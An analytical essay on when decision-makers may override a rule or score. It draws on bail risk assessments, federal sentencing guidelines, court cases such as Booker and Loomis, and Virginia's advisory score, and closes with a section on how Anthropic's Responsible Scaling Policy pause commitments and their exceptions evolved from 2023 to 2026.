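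The same act has a stricter rule for drug charges on which a conviction may lead to presumptive probation. In these cases, the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) require release without money bail unless the court finds that the defendant is a flight risk or a danger. A court that refuses release must give its reasons in a written order. The legislature was therefore able to write a presumption of release, but applied it to only some cases.

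New Jersey went further. Its Criminal Justice Reform Act, which took effect in January 2017, replaced nearly all money bail with release under different levels of monitoring. Courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age, current charge and record. A separate set of guidelines turns the score into a recommended level of monitoring. A judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the order. To keep a defendant in jail, the judge needs a motion from the prosecutor and usually a hearing, and must give written findings and reasons.

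### What the default changed in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges had plenty of room to become more lenient. McKay reports that in roughly the three months before the law, 90 per cent of cases scored low or moderate, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied the effects of the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases from before and after it. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, The Intercept reported in 2020. The rise was larger among people with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall rise had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

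The effect on releases from jail was even smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but it rose by only four. Bail terms can change more than releases do, partly because some defendants would have paid bail anyway. A defendant who can raise $500 is released under either arrangement, and the new rule just saves him the money.

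Missed court dates and new arrests rose too. This disappointed people who had hoped that a score would let courts release more defendants without harming public safety, although some increase is to be expected whenever more people are free to miss a hearing or get arrested. The changes are also difficult to attribute to the score alone. The act altered other rules on the same day, as the drug provision shows, and a comparison of the state before and after June 2011 captures everything that changed at about that time. When Kentucky replaced its instrument with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, neither release rates nor racial disparities changed, according to The Intercept.

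The economist Alex Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants just below and just above the cutoff for it. After the law, defendants with 13 points were recommended for release without money bail, and those with 14 were not. Lenient decisions increased by 50 per cent for defendants just below the cutoff and did not change for those just above it. Judges had the same prediction about each defendant as before the law, so better information cannot account for the difference.

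Albright argues that the law reduced the blame judges face for a visible mistake. People can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved well. This gives her a reason to be harsh that has nothing to do with accuracy. A recommendation from the legislature weakens that reason, because she can point to the law if something goes wrong. The estimate applies to people near the top of the moderate band and need not hold for someone with two points. Still, it suggests that a default can change decisions even when the expert learns nothing from it. Stevenson's results suggest that protection from blame may not be enough to keep judges following the default for years.

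Judges applied the default unequally. In Hardin County, Demontez Campbell received a moderate risk score after he was arrested for burglary in what he described as a domestic dispute at his own house. The judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell, who worked at a Subway restaurant, spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty. A 2019 study that The Intercept cites found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson attributes this to judges reading "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Albright also reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

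Stevenson's study found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends. The two findings are compatible because Stevenson's concerns whether the racial gap in detention changed after the law, while the other concerns how judges treated people with equal scores. Judges who had treated Black defendants more harshly before 2011 could continue to do so through overrides, leaving the gap about the same.

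Kentucky now releases some people before a judge considers their case, so no judge has the chance to override the result of their assessment. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services, staff assess each person arrested on a bailable offence within 24 hours and take the findings to a judge only if the person does not qualify for release before arraignment.

### How often judges depart in New Jersey and New York

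In New Jersey, prosecutors initiate many of the departures. Rengifo and colleagues (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, observed a random sample of 372 hearings in two courts. Prosecutors asked for something other than the recommended monitoring in 16 per cent of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. In 39 per cent of cases, the observers recorded at least one sign of an abbreviated review, such as the judge not telling the defendant his risk score or conditions. Older defendants and most Latino defendants got a more limited review.

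*Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) covers 330 cases observed in a New Jersey courtroom, where departures from the risk score were common. Most defendants were jailed or placed under the strictest form of monitoring, including people the score had rated lower risk. Departures were more likely when there were signs of danger, such as a defendant already being under monitoring or facing several charges. But the sample comes from a single courtroom and includes only detention hearings, which take place when a prosecutor wants the defendant held, so it leaves out the easy cases. The study is therefore better evidence of what leads judges to depart from the score than of how often New Jersey's judges do so.

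*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) has the largest set of figures, covering 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's score runs from 0 to 25 and predicts whether someone will attend every court date. It leads to one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, consider all options, or do not release on recognizance.

| Charge | Score recommended release on recognizance | Judge ordered it, all cases | Judge ordered it when recommended |
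|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

In violent felony cases where the score recommended release on recognizance, judges set bail or ordered detention 41 per cent of the time. Nearly all the other defendants who were not released on recognizance got supervised release. Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) cites later figures that are no closer to the recommendations. In 2024, judges in the city released 22 per cent of people charged with violent felonies on recognizance. Researchers attribute part of the general decline in release on recognizance to judges' growing use of supervised release.

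A defendant's chance of release also depended on the judge and the borough. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed a recommendation of release 72 per cent of the time in the Bronx, but only 39 to 43 per cent of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Based on the score, 87 per cent of Black people and 85 per cent of white people received a recommendation of release, but in violent felony cases judges followed it for 26 per cent of Black defendants and 43 per cent of white defendants. After Goh and colleagues controlled for other differences, including criminal history and housing, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to nine.

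The study concludes that judges give too much weight to old warrants, convictions and unstable housing. The score already accounts for these factors, so a judge who sees a high score and then marks the defendant down for an old warrant is counting the warrant twice. This is a plausible explanation of the pattern, but the study cannot establish that judges looked at the score at all. They may have made up their own minds and agreed with it in minor cases.

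Another possibility is that judges had a different goal. New York law requires judges to base pretrial decisions on what will bring a person back to court, and does not let them detain people for public safety. But it also tells them to consider factors with no proven connection to attendance, such as whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who jails a man accused of a stabbing may be worried about another stabbing rather than a missed hearing. If so, she is overriding the law's choice of what to predict, and showing her that the score is accurate would not change her mind.

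### Testing whether overrides help

A high override rate doesn't prove that judges decided badly, since they may have noticed decisive facts that the score left out. Goh and colleagues point out that 90 per cent of the people who were recommended for release and then released attended every court date. But that figure excludes the people whom judges held, who might have failed to appear if released.

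Comparing judges avoids some of this difficulty. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found that 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations of release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges who followed them often released over three times as many defendants, but the people assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend than those assigned to judges who seldom did. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. The reoffending rate includes everyone assigned to a judge, jailed or not, so a strict judge who was good at identifying dangerous defendants should have had a lower rate.

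If the two groups of judges received similar defendants, this is strong evidence that the stricter judges' additional detentions did little to improve safety. It does not show which overrides, if any, were good. To find that out, economists rely on courts often assigning cases to judges more or less at random.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants whom the score would release. The first releases practically all of them, and 200 miss court or are rearrested. The second releases 700. If she had chosen the 300 to hold at random, about 140 of the 700 would miss court or be rearrested. If only 100 do, she has held 100 of the 200 who would have, so her choices were much better than chance. The algorithm's choices could still be better. If it had held the 300 people with the worst scores and only 90 of the remaining 700 had missed court or been rearrested, the judge would have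 done better to leave the choice to it. Comparing them at the same number of releases ensures that neither looks better merely because it jails more people.

Measured with this approach, 90 per cent of real bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to events that were merely memorable.

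So a court that had to apply one rule to all its judges would usually get better predictions by forbidding overrides. If it could identify the few judges whose overrides improve on the score, it would do better by letting only them override it. This is close to Meehl's proposal to check each expert's exceptions against what happened. Bail is well suited to such a check because a judge sees hundreds of similar cases and most outcomes are known within months.

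Employers have run into the same problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired before it, but managers who made more exceptions ended up with people who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that the exceptions brought in more productive workers, which might have justified the shorter stays.

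Two Canadian studies of convicted offenders also found that staff overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Correctional staff use a scored interview to assign each offender a risk level, which they can then raise or lower if they think the score leaves something out. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo studied these adjustments in Ontario in 2012, with particular attention to sexual offenders, and Guay and Parent studied them in Quebec in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018). Staff probably made many of the adjustments out of caution, since a sexual offence is alarming whether or not the person is likely to commit another.

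In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate, with the help of a score computed from county records. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the system should have shown and found, in contrast to the pretrial research, that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true although they did not know about the fault, and even where an override required a supervisor's approval. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) mentions other child-welfare research in which overrides may have reduced racial disparities.

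These results are more consistent with those from bail and hiring than they seem. In the bail studies, judges were overriding a score that worked as designed. In Allegheny County, a faulty computation had cut the link between the score and the family's records, and the staff had heard the caller's account and could check many of the same records themselves. Noticing an absurd score takes much less skill than making a slightly better prediction than a sound one. A ban on overrides would have let the faulty scores determine decisions about children, but a right to override for any reason would also have allowed the kind of hunch that made the managers' hires worse.

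### What a duty to give reasons can do

Requiring reasons is meant to keep the first kind of override and discourage the second. Someone who knows about a broken leg can write that down in a sentence, but someone with a vague unease has to find words for it and may realize while doing so that it has no basis.

Michael Smith, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, proposes in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (2026) that courts justify in writing every bail decision except release on recognizance, not only departures from a risk score. The court would have to address the facts of the case and the factors in the statute, and issue the document immediately or within a short deadline. He expects this to make judges engage with the law, to impress on them how serious the decision is, and to give others a record they can criticise.

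Smith's duty to explain applies only when a judge makes the stricter choice. New Jersey's rule on recommendations requires an explanation for departures from the score in either direction, including more lenient ones. If Albright is right that judges lean towards harshness because only lenient mistakes are visible, Smith's version has an advantage, since it gives judges a reason to avoid the stricter choice. But it is less useful for checking how judges use a score, because a judge could release every high-risk defendant on recognizance without having to write an explanation.

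An obvious objection to requiring written rulings is that they take time. In Harris County, Texas, hearing officers handled up to 45 people per session by video, spending one or two minutes on each. If half of them needed a written ruling and each ruling took ten minutes, a session of about an hour would take nearly five. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected an order that would have required written reasons in certain Harris County cases, and in 2022 another rejected a requirement to give even spoken reasons based on the statutory factors, because of the burden. Smith replies that if courts cannot explain why they are jailing people, they are prosecuting too many. He may well be right, but a judge with 45 cases to hear the next day cannot reduce the number of prosecutions, and the quickest way for her to comply is to use a stock phrase.

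Smith acknowledges that written reasons can become boilerplate, and suggests that courts require facts specific to the case and provide for prompt review of the ruling. The review probably matters more than the written reasons. In Harris County, judges already reviewed bail one business day later, but they changed it in fewer than 1 per cent of misdemeanour cases. In Kentucky, according to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and there was no penalty for ignoring them. A judge loses little more than a few minutes by writing a reason that nobody reads. In Allegheny County, a supervisor had to approve certain overrides before they took effect, and staff still rejected bad scores.

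Requiring written reasons for an override can also shift discretion to other steps in the process. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers calculate a score for the judge and may formally override its recommendation if they justify the override to the court in writing. Many of the interviewees acknowledged intervening in ways they understood would change what went into the score or came out of it.

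The question about employment shows how easily this can happen. Virginia's officers are trained to count a defendant as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week or is the main carer for a child or relative. One officer told Riley that he did not care whether a man paid tax on his earnings, as long as a job occupied his time for 20 hours. That is reasonable, but another officer might just as reasonably refuse to count a cash job that nobody can confirm. Either answer can move a defendant near a cut-off from one risk level to the next. When the answer produces the recommendation the officer wants, there is no override to justify and nothing in the file for a reviewer to question.

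## Sentencing: when a judge may depart from a guideline or a score

In American bail courts, hardly anyone reviews how a judge uses a risk score. In federal sentencing, the judge has to calculate a recommended range of months and explain her choice, and either side can appeal. That range was also binding from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. The calculation and most of the judges stayed the same after the change.

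### From an offence to a range of months

Congress set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 because it wanted people who had committed similar crimes to receive similar sentences. The Commission issued the first federal guidelines in 1987. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

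The guidelines use a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the criminal record. Each crime has a base level, which in drug cases depends mainly on the drug and its weight. The judge adds levels for facts such as leading a gang or lying at trial, and subtracts them for facts such as admitting guilt. Points for earlier sentences put the defendant in a category from I (little or no record) to VI. The level and category together determine the sentencing range. At level 32, the range is 121 to 151 months in prison for category I and 210 to 262 months for category VI.

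The procedure up to this point is mechanical but not actuarial. The Commission drew on thousands of past sentencing decisions, so the grid largely reflects what judges used to do rather than what happened to the people they sentenced. Nobody can check the grid the way Meehl checked parole formulas, because no later event shows what sentence a person deserved.

### Booker's range with and without the judge's facts

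The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Booker* (2005) concerned Freddie Booker, who had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in his duffel bag. A jury convicted him of possessing at least 50 grams with intent to distribute it, and the statute allowed a sentence of ten years to life. His 23 earlier convictions put him in criminal history category VI under the federal sentencing guidelines.

At a sentencing hearing after the trial, the judge found that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice by lying in court. A jury may convict only if it is sure beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge used a lower standard, the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not.

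| Facts counted | Offence level | Range in category VI |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5 grams, as the jury heard | 32 | 210 to 262 months |
| 658.5 grams, with the judge's addition | 36 | 324 to 405 months |
| 658.5 grams and obstruction of justice | 38 | 360 months to life |

The judge sentenced Booker to 30 years, the bottom of the highest range. On the jury's findings alone, the guidelines would have allowed at most 21 years and 10 months, so more than eight years of his sentence depended on facts the jury had not found.

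The Sixth Amendment guarantees trial by jury in criminal cases. The Court had already held that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. Booker's thirty-year sentence was well within the statute's maximum of life. But five justices held that the maximum that matters is the most a judge may impose based on the facts the jury found. The binding guidelines had set that maximum at 262 months for Booker. Judges could depart from the guidelines if a case had a feature that the Commission had not adequately considered, but this did not make the system constitutional, because in most cases no such feature existed and the judge had to stay within the range.

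A different group of five U.S. Supreme Court justices chose the remedy, and only Ruth Bader Ginsburg belonged to both groups. They struck out the clause that made the guidelines binding. The alternative was to keep the guidelines binding and require juries to find the additional facts, but Justice Breyer argued that Congress would not have wanted this, partly because much of the relevant information comes from a probation officer's report that is often not ready until after the trial. If a range is only advice, a judge's power to impose 30 years does not depend on finding another 566 grams.

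The result did little for Booker's claim to a jury. The same judge could hold the same hearing, find the same facts by the same lower standard, calculate the same range and again impose 30 years. The ruling is weaker evidence against binding rules than it may look, because the Court objected to a binding rule combined with a loose way of establishing the facts it depended on. A binding range would have been constitutional if juries had found those facts, and the statute's ten-year minimum still bound judges. Even when a rule dictates the result, a judge may have a good deal of choice in finding the facts, as Virginia's pretrial officers do when they decide who counts as employed.

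### What a judge must do before leaving the range

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gall v. United States* (2007) set out how judges should use the advisory guidelines. As a student at the University of Iowa, Brian Gall had joined a group selling ecstasy. He delivered pills for seven months, made over $30,000, and then told his partners he was quitting. When prosecutors charged him three and a half years later, he had stopped using drugs, finished his degree and become a carpenter. His guideline range was 30 to 37 months in prison. The judge instead gave him 36 months' probation and wrote a detailed memorandum explaining why prison would serve no purpose.

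An appeals court reversed the sentence, reasoning that going from 30 months to no prison was a 100 per cent departure and needed extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the probation. It pointed out that probation is always 100 per cent below the range, whether the range is one month or 100 years. No one can say what percentage reduction a defendant should get for voluntarily leaving a conspiracy.

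Under the Court's procedure, the judge first calculates the range correctly and hears both sides. She then weighs the factors Congress listed, including the seriousness of the offence, the need to protect the public and the need to avoid unwarranted differences in the sentences of similar defendants. She may not presume that the range is reasonable. If she goes outside it, she must justify the departure, and a major departure needs a stronger reason than a minor one. Finally, she explains the sentence well enough for an appeals court to review it.

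Appeals courts review the procedure behind a sentence strictly but give the judge more leeway on the sentence itself. A wrongly calculated range or a missing explanation is an error, but an appeals court may not reverse a sentence simply because it would have chosen a different one.

*Rita v. United States*, also from 2007, lets an appeals court presume that a sentence within the guideline range is reasonable, but does not let it presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable. A judge who stays within the range therefore runs less risk of reversal and, in an ordinary case, can give a short explanation. This gives a busy judge with no strong view about a case good reason to follow the guidelines.

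*Kimbrough v. United States*, decided the same day as *Gall*, added a different ground for departing from the guidelines. The guidelines then treated a gram of crack as severely as 100 grams of powder cocaine. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228 to 270 months, but the judge thought the ratio unjust and gave him 180. The Court upheld the sentence, noting that the Sentencing Commission had not based the ratio on its usual study of past sentences and had itself criticised the ratio.

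The judge in *Gall* had to point to facts that made the defendant unusual, like an expert who overrides a formula after noticing that someone has a broken leg. The judge in *Kimbrough* thought the rule was wrong for ordinary cases too. Letting judges depart from a rule for that reason can correct a bad rule years before anyone amends it, but it also means that two defendants with identical cases may receive different sentences because their judges disagree about drug policy.

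Courts call the guidelines advisory, but a judge who departs from them must give reasons, and the sentence can be appealed. The guidelines therefore have more force than a threshold that a decision-maker may set aside without explanation. They are close to a presumptive threshold, although the judge may not start by presuming that the range is right.

### The end of formal departures

Until November 2025, a judge could sentence outside the guideline range through a departure, based on a reason in the guidelines manual, or a variance, based on the broader factors in the statute. Judges had to consider departures in the second of three steps and variances in the third.

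The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) announced the removal of the second step, effective November 1, 2025, because courts had increasingly skipped it and applied the statute directly. One attraction of variances was that judges did not have to give advance notice of them, as they did for departures. The Supreme Court established this difference in 2008, according to the National Law Review.

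The amendment deleted most of the manual's departure provisions. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, it kept reductions for defendants who help prosecutors and turned participation in an early disposition programme, which rewards quick guilty pleas, into an adjustment. Judges can still sentence outside the range for any reason the statute allows. The list of approved exceptions mattered when it was the only way to do so, but judges had little use for it once they also had a general power to override the guidelines.

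### How often judges follow the guidelines

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers 66,036 cases from fiscal year 2025, the last full year before the amendment. Judges sentenced within the range in 51.5 per cent of those cases, below it in 43.8 per cent and above it in 4.8 per cent.

Prosecutors asked for or agreed to more than half of the sentences below the guideline range, often because the defendant had given evidence against others or pleaded guilty quickly. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 18.6 per cent of all cases.

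The share of sentences within the guideline range fell from 51.4 per cent in 2019 to 41.9 per cent in 2022 before it recovered. The recovery may reflect the mix of cases rather than greater trust in the guidelines. Immigration cases made up 38 per cent of the 2025 total, and judges stayed within the range in 70 per cent of them. They did so in 40 per cent of all other cases, and in only 29 per cent of drug trafficking cases.

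Older figures suggest that judges in some places have become less likely over the years to sentence within the guideline range. *Sentences Relative to the Guideline Range by Circuit and District* covers about the first nine months after the Booker ruling. In the Fourth Circuit, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina, judges then stayed within the range 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in 2025. The share fell from 69 to 36 per cent in South Carolina but rose from 53 to 61 per cent in eastern North Carolina. The comparison is rough because the Commission changed how it presents its data in 2018, and the mix of crimes may also have changed.

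Federal judges went below the guideline range without the prosecution's support about four times as often as they went above it, while Kentucky's bail judges mostly overrode their default to be stricter. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises Stevenson and Doleac's research, argues that politics makes state judges reluctant to follow lenient recommendations, because most of them have to win elections or reappointment, whereas federal judges serve for life. That could explain the difference, but so could the severity of many federal ranges, which gives judges more reason to go below them than above.

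### How much depends on the judge

Whether judges treat people equally under advisory guidelines is a separate issue from how often they follow the guidelines. In 2025, judges in southern Georgia stayed within the range in 75 per cent of cases and judges in northern Georgia in 35 per cent, though both use the same manual. The gap may arise because the two districts get different kinds of cases, and a low figure can also reflect local prosecutors' policy. In southern California, for example, only 27 per cent of sentences fell within the range, but nearly half of all defendants there got a reduction under the early disposition programme.

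Comparing judges in the same courthouse, where the court assigns cases more or less at random, removes most of these problems. Ryan Scott did this for Boston in *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) and found that the effect of the judge's identity on sentence length had about doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average gap between the most lenient and the most severe judges had grown to more than two years.

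Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) also found, using records of more than 600,000 defendants nationwide, that differences between judges had doubled. Judges who took office after 2005, and so had never worked under binding guidelines, followed them less closely than judges who took office earlier. If that pattern continues, an advisory rule may lose influence as the people who once had to obey it retire.

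These studies are good evidence that discretion has a drawback, since a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge he gets. They can't show whether the benefits outweigh that drawback. Each judge may be fitting sentences to individuals better than before, as Gall's judge arguably did, even while judges disagree more with one another. Bail researchers could compare overrides with later arrests, but no similar test exists for whether Gall deserved probation.

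### Loomis and SCHUFA

Courts have treated predictive scores with more suspicion than guidelines. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk, which the trial judge mentioned when he ruled out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

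*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) recounts Loomis's objection that he could not examine how the software had reached its rating. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge has to name other factors that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry warnings, for instance that the program's workings are a trade secret and that its scores describe groups of offenders rather than a particular person.

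Wisconsin's rule for scores is nearly the reverse of the federal rule for guidelines. A federal judge who finds nothing unusual in a case can sentence within the range, and an appeals court may presume that she was right, but a Wisconsin judge who imposes a prison sentence solely because of a high score has made a legal error.

The Wisconsin rule is hard to apply. Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and a year in prison, and chooses prison because of a high score. She would have chosen probation if the score had been low, so the score was decisive. If the rule forbids that, no score may ever change a sentence, and there is little point in showing one to judges. The more workable reading is that her other reasons must justify prison without the score. But a judge can usually meet this requirement with a few sentences about the seriousness of the crime, and an appeals court then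 cannot tell why she actually chose prison.

In a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how decisions are made in practice rather than at the reasons stated for them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to disclose the details. EU data protection law generally forbids decisions made by automated processing alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

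In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender, which had made the decision, could not explain the score. The ruling does not ban such scores. The law allows automated decisions if, for example, the person explicitly consents or a statute authorises them with suitable safeguards, which normally include the right to human review and to contest the decision.

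Under the Court's test in SCHUFA, a score can count as the decision even if it is formally only advisory. This can happen when a lender reserves the right to approve applicants with bad scores but never does so.

### Virginia's advisory score

Virginia judges often ignore the state's risk score. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent crimes. To free prison space, the legislature asked for a way to divert a quarter of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders to alternatives such as probation, treatment or a shorter stay in a local jail.

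The resulting form applies only to people with no violent record for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. It gives points for factors including age, sex, past convictions and past time in custody. If the total is below a cut-off, the form recommends an alternative to prison or jail. Otherwise the guidelines' original recommendation stands, so the score can reduce a recommended punishment but not increase it. A 2012 check found that 12 per cent of low-risk drug offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years, compared with 44 per cent of those above the cut-off.

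Judges may disregard the recommendation without giving a reason, and nobody can appeal on that ground. Garrett and Monahan examined the records for fiscal year 2016 and found that 42 per cent of the 3,396 people the form rated low risk received an alternative, compared with 23 per cent of those it rated higher risk. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative ranged from 7 to 85 per cent, depending on the judge.

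Even the 42 per cent may overstate the score's influence, since judges might have treated many of these people leniently anyway. Judges diverted 34 per cent of eligible offenders before Virginia adopted the form statewide in 2002 and 33 per cent afterwards, according to the American Constitution Society.

Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. About half said that they always or almost always considered the score. One judge reported paying it very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Training probably did not help, since new judges saw only two slides about the form. Seven in ten judges also called the local alternatives less than adequate, and one reported a wait of thirteen weeks for a first mental health appointment. Judges used alternatives without jail more often in districts with more treatment available, so some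 of the overrides reflect missing services rather than distrust of the score.

The survey also asked about requiring judges to give written reasons when they refuse a low-risk offender an alternative. Six in ten judges expected this to lead to more alternatives, but two-thirds opposed it. One complained that each explanation would take three to ten minutes. Judges refused an alternative to 1,963 low-risk offenders that year, so at ten minutes each, explanations would have taken about 327 hours, or two hours per judge. That burden seems small for a measure that most of the judges expected to work.

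### Legal reasons for and against binding scores

The first argument for binding judges to a score is accuracy. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, Gottfredson and Moriarty quote a 1998 book on violent offenders that called for "the complete replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods". They accept that statistics predict better than people in nearly every setting, but they still want probation officers to keep some discretion, arguing that an officer may notice a rare fact. They also cite a study in which clinicians using a structured checklist predicted violence as well as purely statistical measures did. This supports guided judgment more than free judgment. Gottfredson and Moriarty also warn that people in the justice system tend to concentrate on information that predicts nothing.

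Equal treatment is the stronger argument for a binding score in court. A defendant whose chance of avoiding prison is 7 per cent with one judge and 85 per cent with another can fairly complain that the system is arbitrary, even if part of the gap comes from differences in the judges' cases. A binding score would treat people with the same answers alike, and they could know the result beforehand.

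However, courts hold that a defendant is entitled to a decision about his own case. The U.S. Supreme Court requires an "individualized assessment based on the facts presented" even though the sentencing guidelines already account for dozens of facts. This requirement rests partly on the purpose of punishment. Garrett and Monahan point out that someone who thinks punishment should depend only on what a person deserves for a past crime must reject risk scores, however accurate they are. The legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a compromise in which what the person deserves sets the upper and perhaps the lower limit of a sentence, and predicted risk can affect the choice within those limits. A completely binding score would leave no room for such limits unless its designers had built them in.

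A defendant must also be able to challenge the score. With a public form like Virginia's, he can check whether it lists his age and convictions correctly. With COMPAS, he can check the answers that went in but not what the program did with them. He may also want to argue that the form is wrong about him even if it is right about most people, or that it should not count his sex at all. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, endorses advisory scores and allows defendants to contest adverse findings in open court. If the score were binding, a defendant could still correct a wrong date of birth, but the judge could not act on his broader objections even if he convinced her.

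The remaining reason is that somebody should answer for the decision. A judge signs the sentence and gives her reasons, and a higher court can overturn it. If a score dictates the sentence, she can blame the score, while the people who designed it never met the defendant. SCHUFA and the lenders that use its scores could shift responsibility to each other in much the same way. But personal responsibility can make judges harsh because they fear blame, as Albright's findings from Kentucky suggest.

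Most of these objections are weaker if a score can bind a judge only to be lenient. Hearings and the right to contest evidence exist largely to protect the defendant, who loses little if a low score guarantees him probation. The Sixth Amendment has the same asymmetry, because it requires a jury to find facts that raise the maximum sentence but not facts that lower it. This was one reason Breyer rejected jury findings as the remedy in Booker's case. He thought Congress would not have wanted sentences to be easier to lower than to raise.

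Virginia could therefore make its low-risk recommendation binding without taking much protection away from defendants. Prosecutors would lose the chance to argue that a particular offender was more dangerous than his score indicated, and some of those arguments would be right. The state would also need enough treatment places, because a judge cannot send someone to a programme that her county does not have.

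## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Until February 2026, many people read the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists eight versions of the policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.3 in May 2026. The company writes its own capability thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, decides on the release and can rewrite the thresholds afterwards. By contrast, the U.S. Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for judges it does not employ, and appeals courts check how the judges use them.

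### The if-then promise and its exceptions

The 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a capability with the safeguards a model with that capability would need. Claude was then at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it could substantially help someone commit mass murder with a biological weapon. These safeguards consisted of a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

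*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. They wrote it for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, but the views are their own. Anthropic later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would also withdraw a model already in use and offer a less capable one if it could provide neither the required safeguards nor an adequate substitute for them.

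Anthropic's commitment was a mandatory threshold with listed exceptions, which grew broader. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Because the leading companies are rarely far apart in capability, this broader exception could cover ordinary competition as well as emergencies.

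The board could also change the policy itself without the agreement of anyone outside the company. It did have to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

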